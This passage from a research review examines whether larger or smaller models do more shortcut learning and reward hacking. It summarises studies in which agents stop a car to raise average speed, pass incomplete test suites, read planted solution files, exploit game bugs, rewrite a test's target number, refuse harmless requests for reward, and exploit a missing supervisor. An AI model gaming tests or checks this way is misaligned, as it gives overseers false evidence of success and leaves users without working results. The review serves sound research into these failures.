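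The clearest case comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe its 11 winning tasks. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In all ten solved examples, the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so a model could judge each bet by its result. The test question breaks that pattern. For instance, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, and he wins. The expected value of the bet is

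$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.7 \text{ dollars}$$

so taking it was a mistake, although it paid off.

The smallest models guessed, while models trained with more than a certain amount of compute scored below chance because they had picked up the misleading pattern. In several families, scores kept falling as compute increased, but GPT-4 did well.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found similar reversals when they ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again. It fell steadily on four others and rose steadily on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task, and that small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones can do only the distractor, and large ones can ignore the distractor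 and do the real task. They did not test this explanation, and on many of the U-shaped tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest. But adding a single solved example to the prompt made the four declining curves U-shaped or flat.

On this account, the middle-sized model does worst on Hindsight Neglect, whereas it did best in the watermark example. The results differ because the watermarks were harder to learn than the core feature, while the shortcut in Hindsight Neglect, judging a bet by its result, is easier than using its expected value.

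More recent work gives mixed evidence on whether larger models learn more from examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in-context learning improved with size in most model families, but a medium-sized model did better in a few. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) reports that solved examples raised Qwen3's accuracy on one task by 37.3 points at 8 billion parameters, 35.0 at 14 billion and 14.7 at 32 billion. Neither paper tested shortcuts, but a model that needs the examples less may also be less likely to copy an accidental pattern in them.

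### Tests on current models

The trend of 2022 and 2023 has not generally held. Recent comparisons within model families mostly find little difference between sizes or a modest advantage for larger models. None repeats Tang's experiment, which put triggers in the solved examples, so the evidence on that question still comes from GPT-2 and OPT.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from MNLI's sentence pairs and tested whether models could still classify them. Without nouns, many pairs are hard or impossible for people to judge, so a model that still does well is probably using other cues, such as negation. If $s$ is a model's accuracy and $c$ is chance, the share of its performance that survives is

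$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{no nouns}} - c}{s_{\text{ordinary}} - c}$$

OLMo 3, an open model family, comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on the same data. The smaller model kept 68% of its performance and the larger one 70%, so both still classified more than 70% of the pairs correctly. On ANLI, a dataset designed to exclude such cues, they kept only 14% and 19%, respectively.

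The models had received no fine-tuning on MNLI and no solved examples, so they must have learned these cues in pretraining. Memorization of test items is unlikely to explain the result, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote 368 new pairs with the help of other language models, and all eight models they tested kept more of their performance on pairs in MNLI's style than on pairs without its cues. The experiment shows that models of both sizes can use the cues when the nouns are missing, but not how much either size relies on them when the sentence is complete.

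A misleading hint in the prompt is a simpler kind of cue. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of answers that switched to the hinted option fell only from about 27% to 20% as model size increased, and that one type of hint influenced a larger model more than a smaller one.

Smaller models also outperform larger ones on some tasks that combine images and text. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 such cases and let both models in each pair reason step by step. The larger model's typical disadvantage disappeared, but in 96 cases the larger model still did worse. Some of these failures may be unrelated to shortcuts.

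Reasoning before answering may matter more than size. When nouns were removed in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment, the reasoning model Grok 4.7 kept 43% of its performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, whereas every other system kept at least 1.5 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI. This result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, and that model also scored lower than most of the others on ordinary MNLI.

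Reasoning can introduce shortcuts too. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones of similar size and found the ordinary ones about 10% more robust to phrases that merely sound like careful thought. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied how long models reasoned. More reasoning did little harm on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. But when the models had to predict grades without solved examples, longer reasoning led some to abandon sensible first guesses and rely on plausible but irrelevant features. Solved examples largely corrected this, because the models could learn from them which features predicted the grades.

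## Reward exploits that larger models find first

Unlike an image classifier, an agent has to find a shortcut and carry it out before training can reinforce it. Either step may take skill, so a small agent may behave honestly only because it can't find or use the shortcut.

Coming across an exploit is partly a matter of chance. If each attempt at a task has probability $p$ of containing the exploit, the probability that at least one of $G$ attempts contains it is

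$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

An exploit that turns up once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 6.2% chance in 64. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems whose automatic checks had a loophole. Making more attempts per problem could cause widespread hacking to start earlier in training. A more capable model might get the same effect by finding the exploit in a larger share of its attempts.

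Once a model has found an exploit, training can spread it quickly. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, makes several attempts at each problem and reinforces each attempt in proportion to

$$a = \frac{q - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $q$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If one attempt in 16 earns the full reward through an exploit and the rest earn nothing, its $a$ is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. If eight of the 16 had earned the reward, each would get only 1. A rare exploit can therefore take over even if it hardly ever appears before training. Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate did not determine when hacking took over, and that it sometimes took longer in a model that had hacked more at the start.

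### Stopping a car to speed up traffic

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of how reward hacking depends on an agent's abilities. They used four simulated environments: highway traffic, COVID epidemic response, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For these environments, they wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and measured the true reward separately. They varied the width and depth of the agents' networks, which changed the parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

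In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. The highway traffic then flowed freely, which raised the average speed, but the average commute time also rose because the stopped car never arrived.

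An invented example with 20 highway cars, one ramp car and a one-kilometer stretch of road shows how both averages can rise:

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 20 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Average travel time after ten minutes | 50 s | 66.7 s |

If the highway cars travel at speed $v$ while the ramp car waits, stopping it raises the average speed whenever

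$$\frac{20\,v}{21} > 20$$

which means any $v$ above 21 meters per second. The other cars need to gain only one meter per second to make up for a car that isn't moving. A stopped car can't pull the average speed down any further than this, but its travel time keeps growing.

Merging took very little capacity. One network that Pan and colleagues judged acceptable on this task had only four hidden units. Stopping doesn't seem to take much either, since a network of almost any size can output a command to brake. The larger networks' advantage was therefore probably in finding the strategy, not in carrying it out. Pan and colleagues did not test this, and they always made the critic (a second network, which estimates future reward during training) the same size as the agent's network. The larger agents therefore also had larger critics, which might have been better at detecting that stopping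 increased the reward.

### Nine flawed rewards

Across the nine proxies, the results were mixed:

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell with size | Abrupt fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
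| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Larger networks earned less true reward in five cases, and in four of them the drop was abrupt. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions because the agent switches to a different strategy at a certain size.

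In two of the five cases, the larger network pursued an incomplete goal more competently and did nothing like cheating. In the COVID task, it tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did well on health and the economy and lost true reward only because early restrictions are unpopular. In the insulin task, the larger network lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward from the viewpoint of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. At their prices of \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more. A patient who could afford that treatment might well prefer it.

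Greater capability can also increase the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. A few agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let it survive without playing.

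Ability can also come from longer training or more precise control, and both can lower the true reward. When the Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, a larger network did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, giving a network of fixed size more precise control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

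Reward hacking also depends on how closely the proxy tracks the true reward. The most vivid example, which used speed in place of commute time, involved the only proxy that correlated negatively with the true reward. Hacking also occurred with proxies that had a clear positive correlation, but not when the correlation was very high.

### Predicting a larger model from a smaller one

Abrupt changes make tests on small models less useful as a warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent they trusted. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

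Deng and colleagues had more success predicting when hacking would take over. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict how many steps it would take before half of the 4-billion-parameter model's attempts were hacks. Across eight training setups, the typical error was 11.3%. The simulator also needed samples of the larger model's behavior from before training. Because it is fitted to hacking that occurs in the smaller model, it would have little basis for predicting an exploit that only the larger one can find.

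### Learning what a test suite misses

Coding models offer a newer and more detailed test of whether reward hacking requires ability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained language models on competition programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite, which had three known weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete suite measured the true reward. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete suite and less than 10% on the complete one.

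In the main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model at first improved on both suites. Its pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 86%. By the end, about 65% of its solutions were hacks.

To see what the model was learning, Beigi and colleagues showed it the same set of solutions throughout training. They asked whether each one really solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and whether a specific gap in the tests would explain a wrong solution passing. Two other language models scored the answers. These abilities emerged in order:

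| Ability or behavior | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
| Explaining which gap it exploits | 103 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 |

The order is plausible because a model can't recognize a gap between the tests and the task without some idea of what each requires. The answers also helped predict later behavior. When a model hacked less than 5% of the time but showed all three abilities on many of the solutions, its hack rate averaged 37% only 20 steps later.

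However, a model can find an exploit by accident, without understanding it. In one example from step 40, the model submitted a hack and described it as a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote in its reasoning that the same trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. Some of the understanding may therefore come from rewards for early, accidental hacks.

Beigi and colleagues also compared models of different sizes with the same training budget:

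| Parameters | Hack rate | Solutions on which the model showed all three abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, but their written comparison of sizes covers only these three. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families had hack rates between 45% and 50%, so the result isn't limited to one family.

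The jump between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is much better evidence than the smaller rise that follows. Elsewhere, Beigi and colleagues give the table's 62% figure for a 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning (training to follow requests). With instruction tuning, the model scored 74%. The 14-billion-parameter results match those of the instruction-tuned model in the main experiment. If the table mixes the two kinds of model, some of the rise from 7 to 14 billion comes from instruction tuning rather than size.

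A program that fails both test suites doesn't count as a hack, so the smallest model could have a low hack rate without solving the problems honestly. The model might also have started hacking with more training. The 14-billion-parameter model didn't hack persistently until step 164, and a smaller one could take longer.

Two further experiments separate the ability to hack from its use. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding test barely changed. This suggests that the abilities contribute to hacking, although suppressing them also increased ordinary failures. In the other experiment, they switched a model that was hacking 40% of the time to rewards based on the complete test suite. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps, but it could still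 explain the gaps about as well as before. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164.

### When the exploit is easy to find

If a larger model's advantage comes from finding and using difficult exploits, it should disappear when the exploit is easy. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid puzzles presented as text. In one puzzle, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track but earns reward for each arrow tile it crosses in the right direction, so it can collect reward by stepping back and forth over a single tile.

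Models of every size settled on this exploit during training. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, the proxy reward reached about 22, while the true reward ended near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps. No model showed this gap between proxy and true reward before training. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models are competent enough to find the nearest source of reward immediately, and then never try the better strategy. In another puzzle, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this behavior but did not prevent it.

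In the other puzzle, a shortcut reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model earned a true reward of about 25 and a proxy reward of about 40. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model earned a true reward of about 10 and a proxy reward of about 25. The gap between the two rewards is 15 for both sizes in these rounded figures, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower at 14 billion. The larger model did better at the task but exploited the missing supervisor just as much. They stopped its training early because of the cost, so its final result could differ.

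Even when model size affects reward hacking, larger models don't always hack more. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models resisted hacking much better than smaller ones under one training algorithm.

The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of scale from the reward-hacking rates of different models, because the models differ in more than size. In a benchmark it cites, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

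### The size of the grader

In all of these experiments, the reward came from a fixed formula or program. Developers also use reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model's size can matter separately from that of the policy, the model that learns from its scores. A small reward model could itself rely on shortcuts, such as giving longer answers higher scores, and a policy could then exploit them.

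Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the size of the policy and the size of the reward model separately. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each one.

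One way to optimize is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far this selection moves the answers away from the policy's usual ones. The true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and then falls as selection increasingly favors the reward model's mistakes. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

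Larger reward models led to better true scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. The size of the policy mattered much less. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started out better and gained less from optimization. But both had almost the same gap between proxy and true scores, and their true scores peaked at about the same KL divergence.

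This seems to conflict with the results of Pan and Beigi, but the comparison covers only two policies, one just five times as large as the other. Both could already write fluent answers, so they may have been equally able to find the reward model's flaws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) even found that, among models trained without a separate reward model, smaller ones relied more on simple features such as length.

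The benefit of a larger reward model is less dependable when other things vary too. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested eight reward models on pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was sound. The other usually looked just as polished but had a flaw, such as an unsupported appeal to authority or a missing caveat. These are the shares of 967 pairs in which each reward model preferred the sound answer:

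| Reward model | Parameters | Preferred the sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| GRM | 3 billion | 74.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| FsfairX | 8 billion | 71.8% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% |

The largest reward model did worse than one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The two InternLM2 models are a fairer comparison, and the larger one scored almost ten points higher overall. But it did worse on two of the 13 kinds of flaw, both involving fake or unsupported authority. On one of these, it scored 79.1%, against 95.5% for the smaller model.

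Liu and colleagues then made the reward models harder to fool without making them larger. Each model computes its score as $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is its internal description of the answer and $w$ is a list of weights. The researchers used examples that had fooled the model to find the directions in $h$ associated with particular flaws, and reduced the weight that $w$ gave to those directions. On the targeted flaws, the models preferred the sound answer 21.1 percentage points more often on average. This shows that $h$ already contained the information needed to reject many of the flawed answers. Similarly, Menon and colleagues found that large image networks could still represent the features of rare groups they misclassified.

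These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who trained all their reward models on the same kind of data and varied only their size. The eight models in the table were trained differently from one another. The tests also differ in difficulty, because Liu and colleagues used a fixed set of flawed answers, whereas optimization keeps pushing a policy toward whatever the reward model gets wrong.

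### A remedy that reversed at 70 billion parameters

A method that reduces reward hacking in smaller models may not do so in larger ones. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first taught models to hack rewards, so the models did not have to discover an exploit themselves. They then applied five methods that train a model to give consistent answers, mostly by fine-tuning it on its own answers, and measured whether hacking decreased.

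In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, hacking decreased in 58% of 125 runs, and the average change across runs was about −9 percentage points. In models with 70 billion parameters, it increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may carry out hacking strategies more coherently, so that training for consistency reinforces them.

If each of the ten runs had independently had a 58% chance of reducing hacking, the probability that none would do so would be about 1 in 6,000. But the runs weren't independent, because they came from only two versions of one model, with a single run for each method. The 70-billion-parameter models also went through their training data 20 times, compared with three times for the smaller models, and at half the learning rate. The reversal could be due to the longer training rather than to size.

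Africa and Mani also trained models to rely on a spurious cue in restaurant reviews, where mentions of "ambiance" went with positive ratings. The same five methods had no consistent effect on the smaller models' reliance on this cue, but reduced it in nine of ten runs at 70 billion parameters. The change in model size and training settings made the methods more effective against this ordinary shortcut, even though it made them counterproductive against reward hacking.

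## Reward gaming when the intended task is too hard

In Pan's traffic simulation and Beigi's programming problems, larger models hacked more, probably because smaller ones missed the exploit or couldn't use it. Smaller models can hack more when every model can find the exploit but only a large one can do the task, because they have few other ways to earn reward.

### What training gets to reinforce

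Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, honest or not. Suppose that a fraction $e$ of a model's attempts earn the reward through an exploit, and a fraction $h$ earn it by doing the task. The exploit's share of the rewarded attempts is then

$$\frac{e}{e+h}$$

Some invented numbers show how this share could depend on size:

| Exploit | Model | Attempts using the exploit | Honest successes | Exploit's share of rewarded attempts |
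|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | Small | 10% | 2% | 83% |
| Easy to find | Large | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| Hard to find | Small | 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Hard to find | Large | 5% | 60% | 8% |

Both models find the easy exploit equally often, but the small model has hardly any honest successes for training to reinforce instead. The small model almost never produces the hard exploit, so that exploit makes up a larger share of the large model's rewarded attempts, even though the large model solves far more of the problems honestly.

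These shares describe only the start of training. To see what happens next, suppose that the model tries the exploit with probability $p$ and the honest method otherwise. The exploit works a fraction $u$ of the time, and the honest method a fraction $s$. If training simply follows the slope of the average reward, the log-odds of trying the exploit change at a rate proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,(u-s)$$

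The exploit spreads if it works more often than the honest method, but it spreads slowly if the model rarely tries it. If the exploits in the table always work, the easy one at first spreads about three times as fast in the small model as in the large one, and the hard one spreads about 180 times as fast in the large model as in the small one.

Skill at the task therefore delays an exploit but does not rule it out. An exploit that always works earns more reward on average than an honest method that sometimes fails, and this advantage disappears only as the honest method's success rate approaches 100%.

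### Refusing when in doubt

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao and colleagues found that larger models hacked their reward less. They trained four versions of Qwen3-VL, ranging from 2 to 32 billion parameters, on images paired with text requests. The models had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

Their simplest reward depended on whether the request was risky and whether the response contained a stock refusal such as "I cannot". The model gained 3 points for refusing a risky request and lost 3 for answering it. It gained 1.5 points for answering a harmless request and lost 1.5 for refusing it. The only other factors were small adjustments for length and repetition, so an irrelevant answer to a harmless request earned as much as a good one.

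These points also favor refusing when in doubt. If a model puts the chance that a request is risky at $q$, refusing has the higher expected reward when

$$3q - 1.5(1-q) \;>\; -3q + 1.5(1-q)$$

which is true for any $q$ above one third. About 36% of the training requests were risky, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would do best to refuse everything. A model that could tell them apart would only lose points by refusing harmless requests. This may be why smaller models hacked more, although Yao and colleagues did not measure how well each size recognized risk.

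A second reward gave fewer points for the choice between answering and refusing, and added up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer. To measure hacking, the researchers had a much larger Qwen model label each response. A response counted as hacking if, for example, it refused without good reason or ignored the question.

| Parameters | Hacking, simple reward | Hacking, better reward | Worse than before training, better reward |
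|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

With the simple reward, nearly all of the improvement came between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The two largest models differed by only about three responses out of 320 test requests. The smallest model was also the only one whose parameters were stored in 4 bits during the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

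The simple reward still made the largest model's responses worse overall. The judge rated 54.9% of them worse than the ones the model had given before reinforcement learning, and the average score fell by 0.64 on a ten-point scale. This is consistent with the model's low hacking rate, because a response can get worse without counting as hacking. That low rate may also partly reflect a better starting point.

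Yao and colleagues separated the effect of training from the models' starting point by looking at responses that earned more reward after training than before. For both the smallest and the largest model, hacking was more common among these responses than among responses in general. Training therefore rewarded new failures at both sizes.

The better reward raised average quality at every size, though about a quarter of the largest model's responses still got worse. With the better reward, the 4-billion-parameter model hacked slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter model did with the simple one. A third reward added points for naming things visible in the picture. It increased hacking by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at every size compared with the better reward, probably because a model could earn the added points by listing objects.

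### When every model can use the exploit

Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test with a reward that took no skill to exploit. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points whatever the request was. Other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1 point, and the rest lost 1. Skill at the task did not help earn this reward, so the argument from honest success gives no reason to expect a larger model to hack less.

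The share of responses that were hacks depended on the training algorithm. With GRPO, it was between 48% and 53% at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, it was 67% to 68%. With DAPO, a GRPO variant that limits the size of updates differently, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion.

The results for GRPO and RLOO therefore match the expectation, but those for DAPO don't. Yao and colleagues suggest that DAPO's limits on updates help larger models keep their responses varied, while the smallest model lacks the capacity to do so, but they did not test this. Repeating the sentence was always the best policy, so a model that hacked less had also learned its reward less completely.

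### Half-met criteria

Real graders are harder to fool than that, but some of their mistakes take little skill to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A grader model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met.

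Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Three stronger models checked the grader's decisions. At regular points in training, the researchers took the criteria for which a model had newly gained credit and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected.

This share began near 39% at every model size and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The larger models gave better answers according to the checkers, but they gained undeserved credit at about the same rate as the smaller ones.

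Model size mattered so little partly because a model didn't need to discover a trick to get undeserved credit. Across the study's main experiments, 36% of undeserved credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion with several parts. In another 35%, the grader inferred something the answer didn't state, and in the remaining 29%, the answer was on topic but didn't make the required point.

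Still, a model that does better at the intended task should have a smaller share of undeserved credit, as in the invented example. The measure may miss this difference because it counts only new credits. A larger model already meets many of the easier criteria, so the rest are likely to be hard for it too.

Changing the grader had a much larger effect than changing the size of the trained model. When the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded a 7-billion-parameter model in training, the share of undeserved credit on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reward model size mattered more than policy size.

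Smaller graders from the same developer were sometimes easier to fool. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with the majority verdict of the three checkers, using answers from a model that had not yet had this training:

| Grader | Criteria wrongly credited, medicine | Criteria wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 13.0% |
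| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.7% |

The two GPT-OSS models made almost the same number of these errors despite a sixfold difference in size, so a small grader is not always a weak one. As in *HARVE*, these rates come from a fixed set of answers, so they may understate what a policy could learn to exploit.

### Harder games and better-hidden answers

If models hack because a task is too hard, making the task harder should increase hacking in the same model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text versions of puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. Each model could browse files where the researchers had planted the puzzle's solution and a copy of the game's code with an exploitable bug. A program recorded whether the model read the solution or used the bug.

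They tested five models from different developers at five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, they cut the number of guesses from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, they raised the number of disks from three to seven, and in a sliding-tile puzzle they shuffled the tiles more. Hacking increased with difficulty for most models and games. In one Wordle game with two guesses, the model first read the code and noticed that the game completed short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to guess a single letter to find out the rest.

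Roth and colleagues then kept the game the same and made the solution harder to find. At the easiest level the instructions gave the file's location, and at the hardest the file was encrypted and placed among many decoys. The models hacked less as the difficulty rose. Two of them, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.5, always hacked when the instructions gave the location and never hacked when they didn't.

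These experiments vary both parts of the invented example, the chance of honest success and the chance of finding the exploit, and hacking increases or decreases as expected each time. But Roth and colleagues did not train the models on the games, so reinforcement during the experiment can't explain this pattern. The models must have already had the tendency, perhaps from earlier training on other tasks.

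Reading the solution file is also a broad criterion for hacking. The instructions told the model it had access to files and did not forbid reading them, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity. A model with only two guesses left may simply explore more. Curiosity is a less likely explanation for models that described the bug in their reasoning and then used it.

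### Changing the question

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tracked models during training on a task they could either solve or fake. The model has to combine several numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its solution in one file and earns the reward if a test in a second file passes, but it can edit both files. The researchers kept the original problem separately, so they could always tell whether the model had solved it.

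Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning, six got better at the arithmetic and did not learn to cheat. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, began cheating when their true success rates leveled off.

One of the 3-billion-parameter model's attempts shows what this looks like. It had to reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failures it worked out that

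$$96 + 83 + 6 - 10 = 175$$

and changed the target to 175. By the end of training, it cheated on about 60% of problems, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

Size had no consistent effect even among these closely related models. In the general-purpose Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat and the 7-billion-parameter model didn't. In the Coder family, it was the other way round.

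Larger models tended to become more prone to cheating after training on a few examples of it. Khalifa and colleagues first trained the models to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were cheats it had used when it could not find an answer. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B went from no cheating to cheating on 96% of problems, and Qwen3-8B also cheated on most of them. Two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%. But Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, so size was not the only factor.

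The smaller models may have needed more examples to learn to cheat. When Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of cheats to 10% or 20% in a smaller set of 2,000 solutions, all three 3-billion-parameter models they tested learned to cheat, one of them on about 80% of problems. The training method also differed with size. They updated all the parameters in the smaller models but trained the larger ones with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters.

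Qwen2.5-7B cheated even though the task was within its ability. When the researchers removed the cheats from the imitation data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the model solved about 78% of problems honestly and almost never cheated. But rewriting the test works every time, so once the model had learned to do that, it earned more reward by cheating than by working honestly. This is the case in which $u$ is greater than $s$ even though $s$ is high.

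In this model and in Qwen3-8B, the true success rate fell as cheating began. Some of that fall is automatic, because an attempt that rewrites the test instead of solving the problem counts as a failure. The fall is therefore weak evidence that difficulty triggered the cheating. The plateau in the two models that discovered cheating by themselves is better evidence, but it comes from only two training runs.

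### Programs that pass only the visible tests

A developer who asks an AI agent to write a large program often has to rely on tests to judge the result. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how misleading this can be with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agent received a description of the program and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. A hidden set tested the same features in combination. If $v$ and $t$ are the shares of visible and hidden tests that a program passes, the gap is

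$$\Delta = v - t$$

All the models passed nearly all of the visible tests, but weaker models passed far fewer of the hidden ones. From the weaker models' larger gaps between visible and hidden pass rates, Zhao and colleagues conclude that less capable models hack more.

The result is weak evidence about the effect of size itself, because "weaker" here means a lower score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the models came from several developers, with different training and often different software around them. Some strong models also had large gaps. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points with each of three methods for searching through candidate programs.

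The gap is also a doubtful measure of hacking. When every model passes almost all the visible tests, $v$ is close to 1 and the gap is close to $1 - t$, the failure rate on the hidden tests. A programmer who passes 80% of the hidden tests and a less skilled one who passes 50% would have gaps of about 20 and 50 points even if neither cheated.

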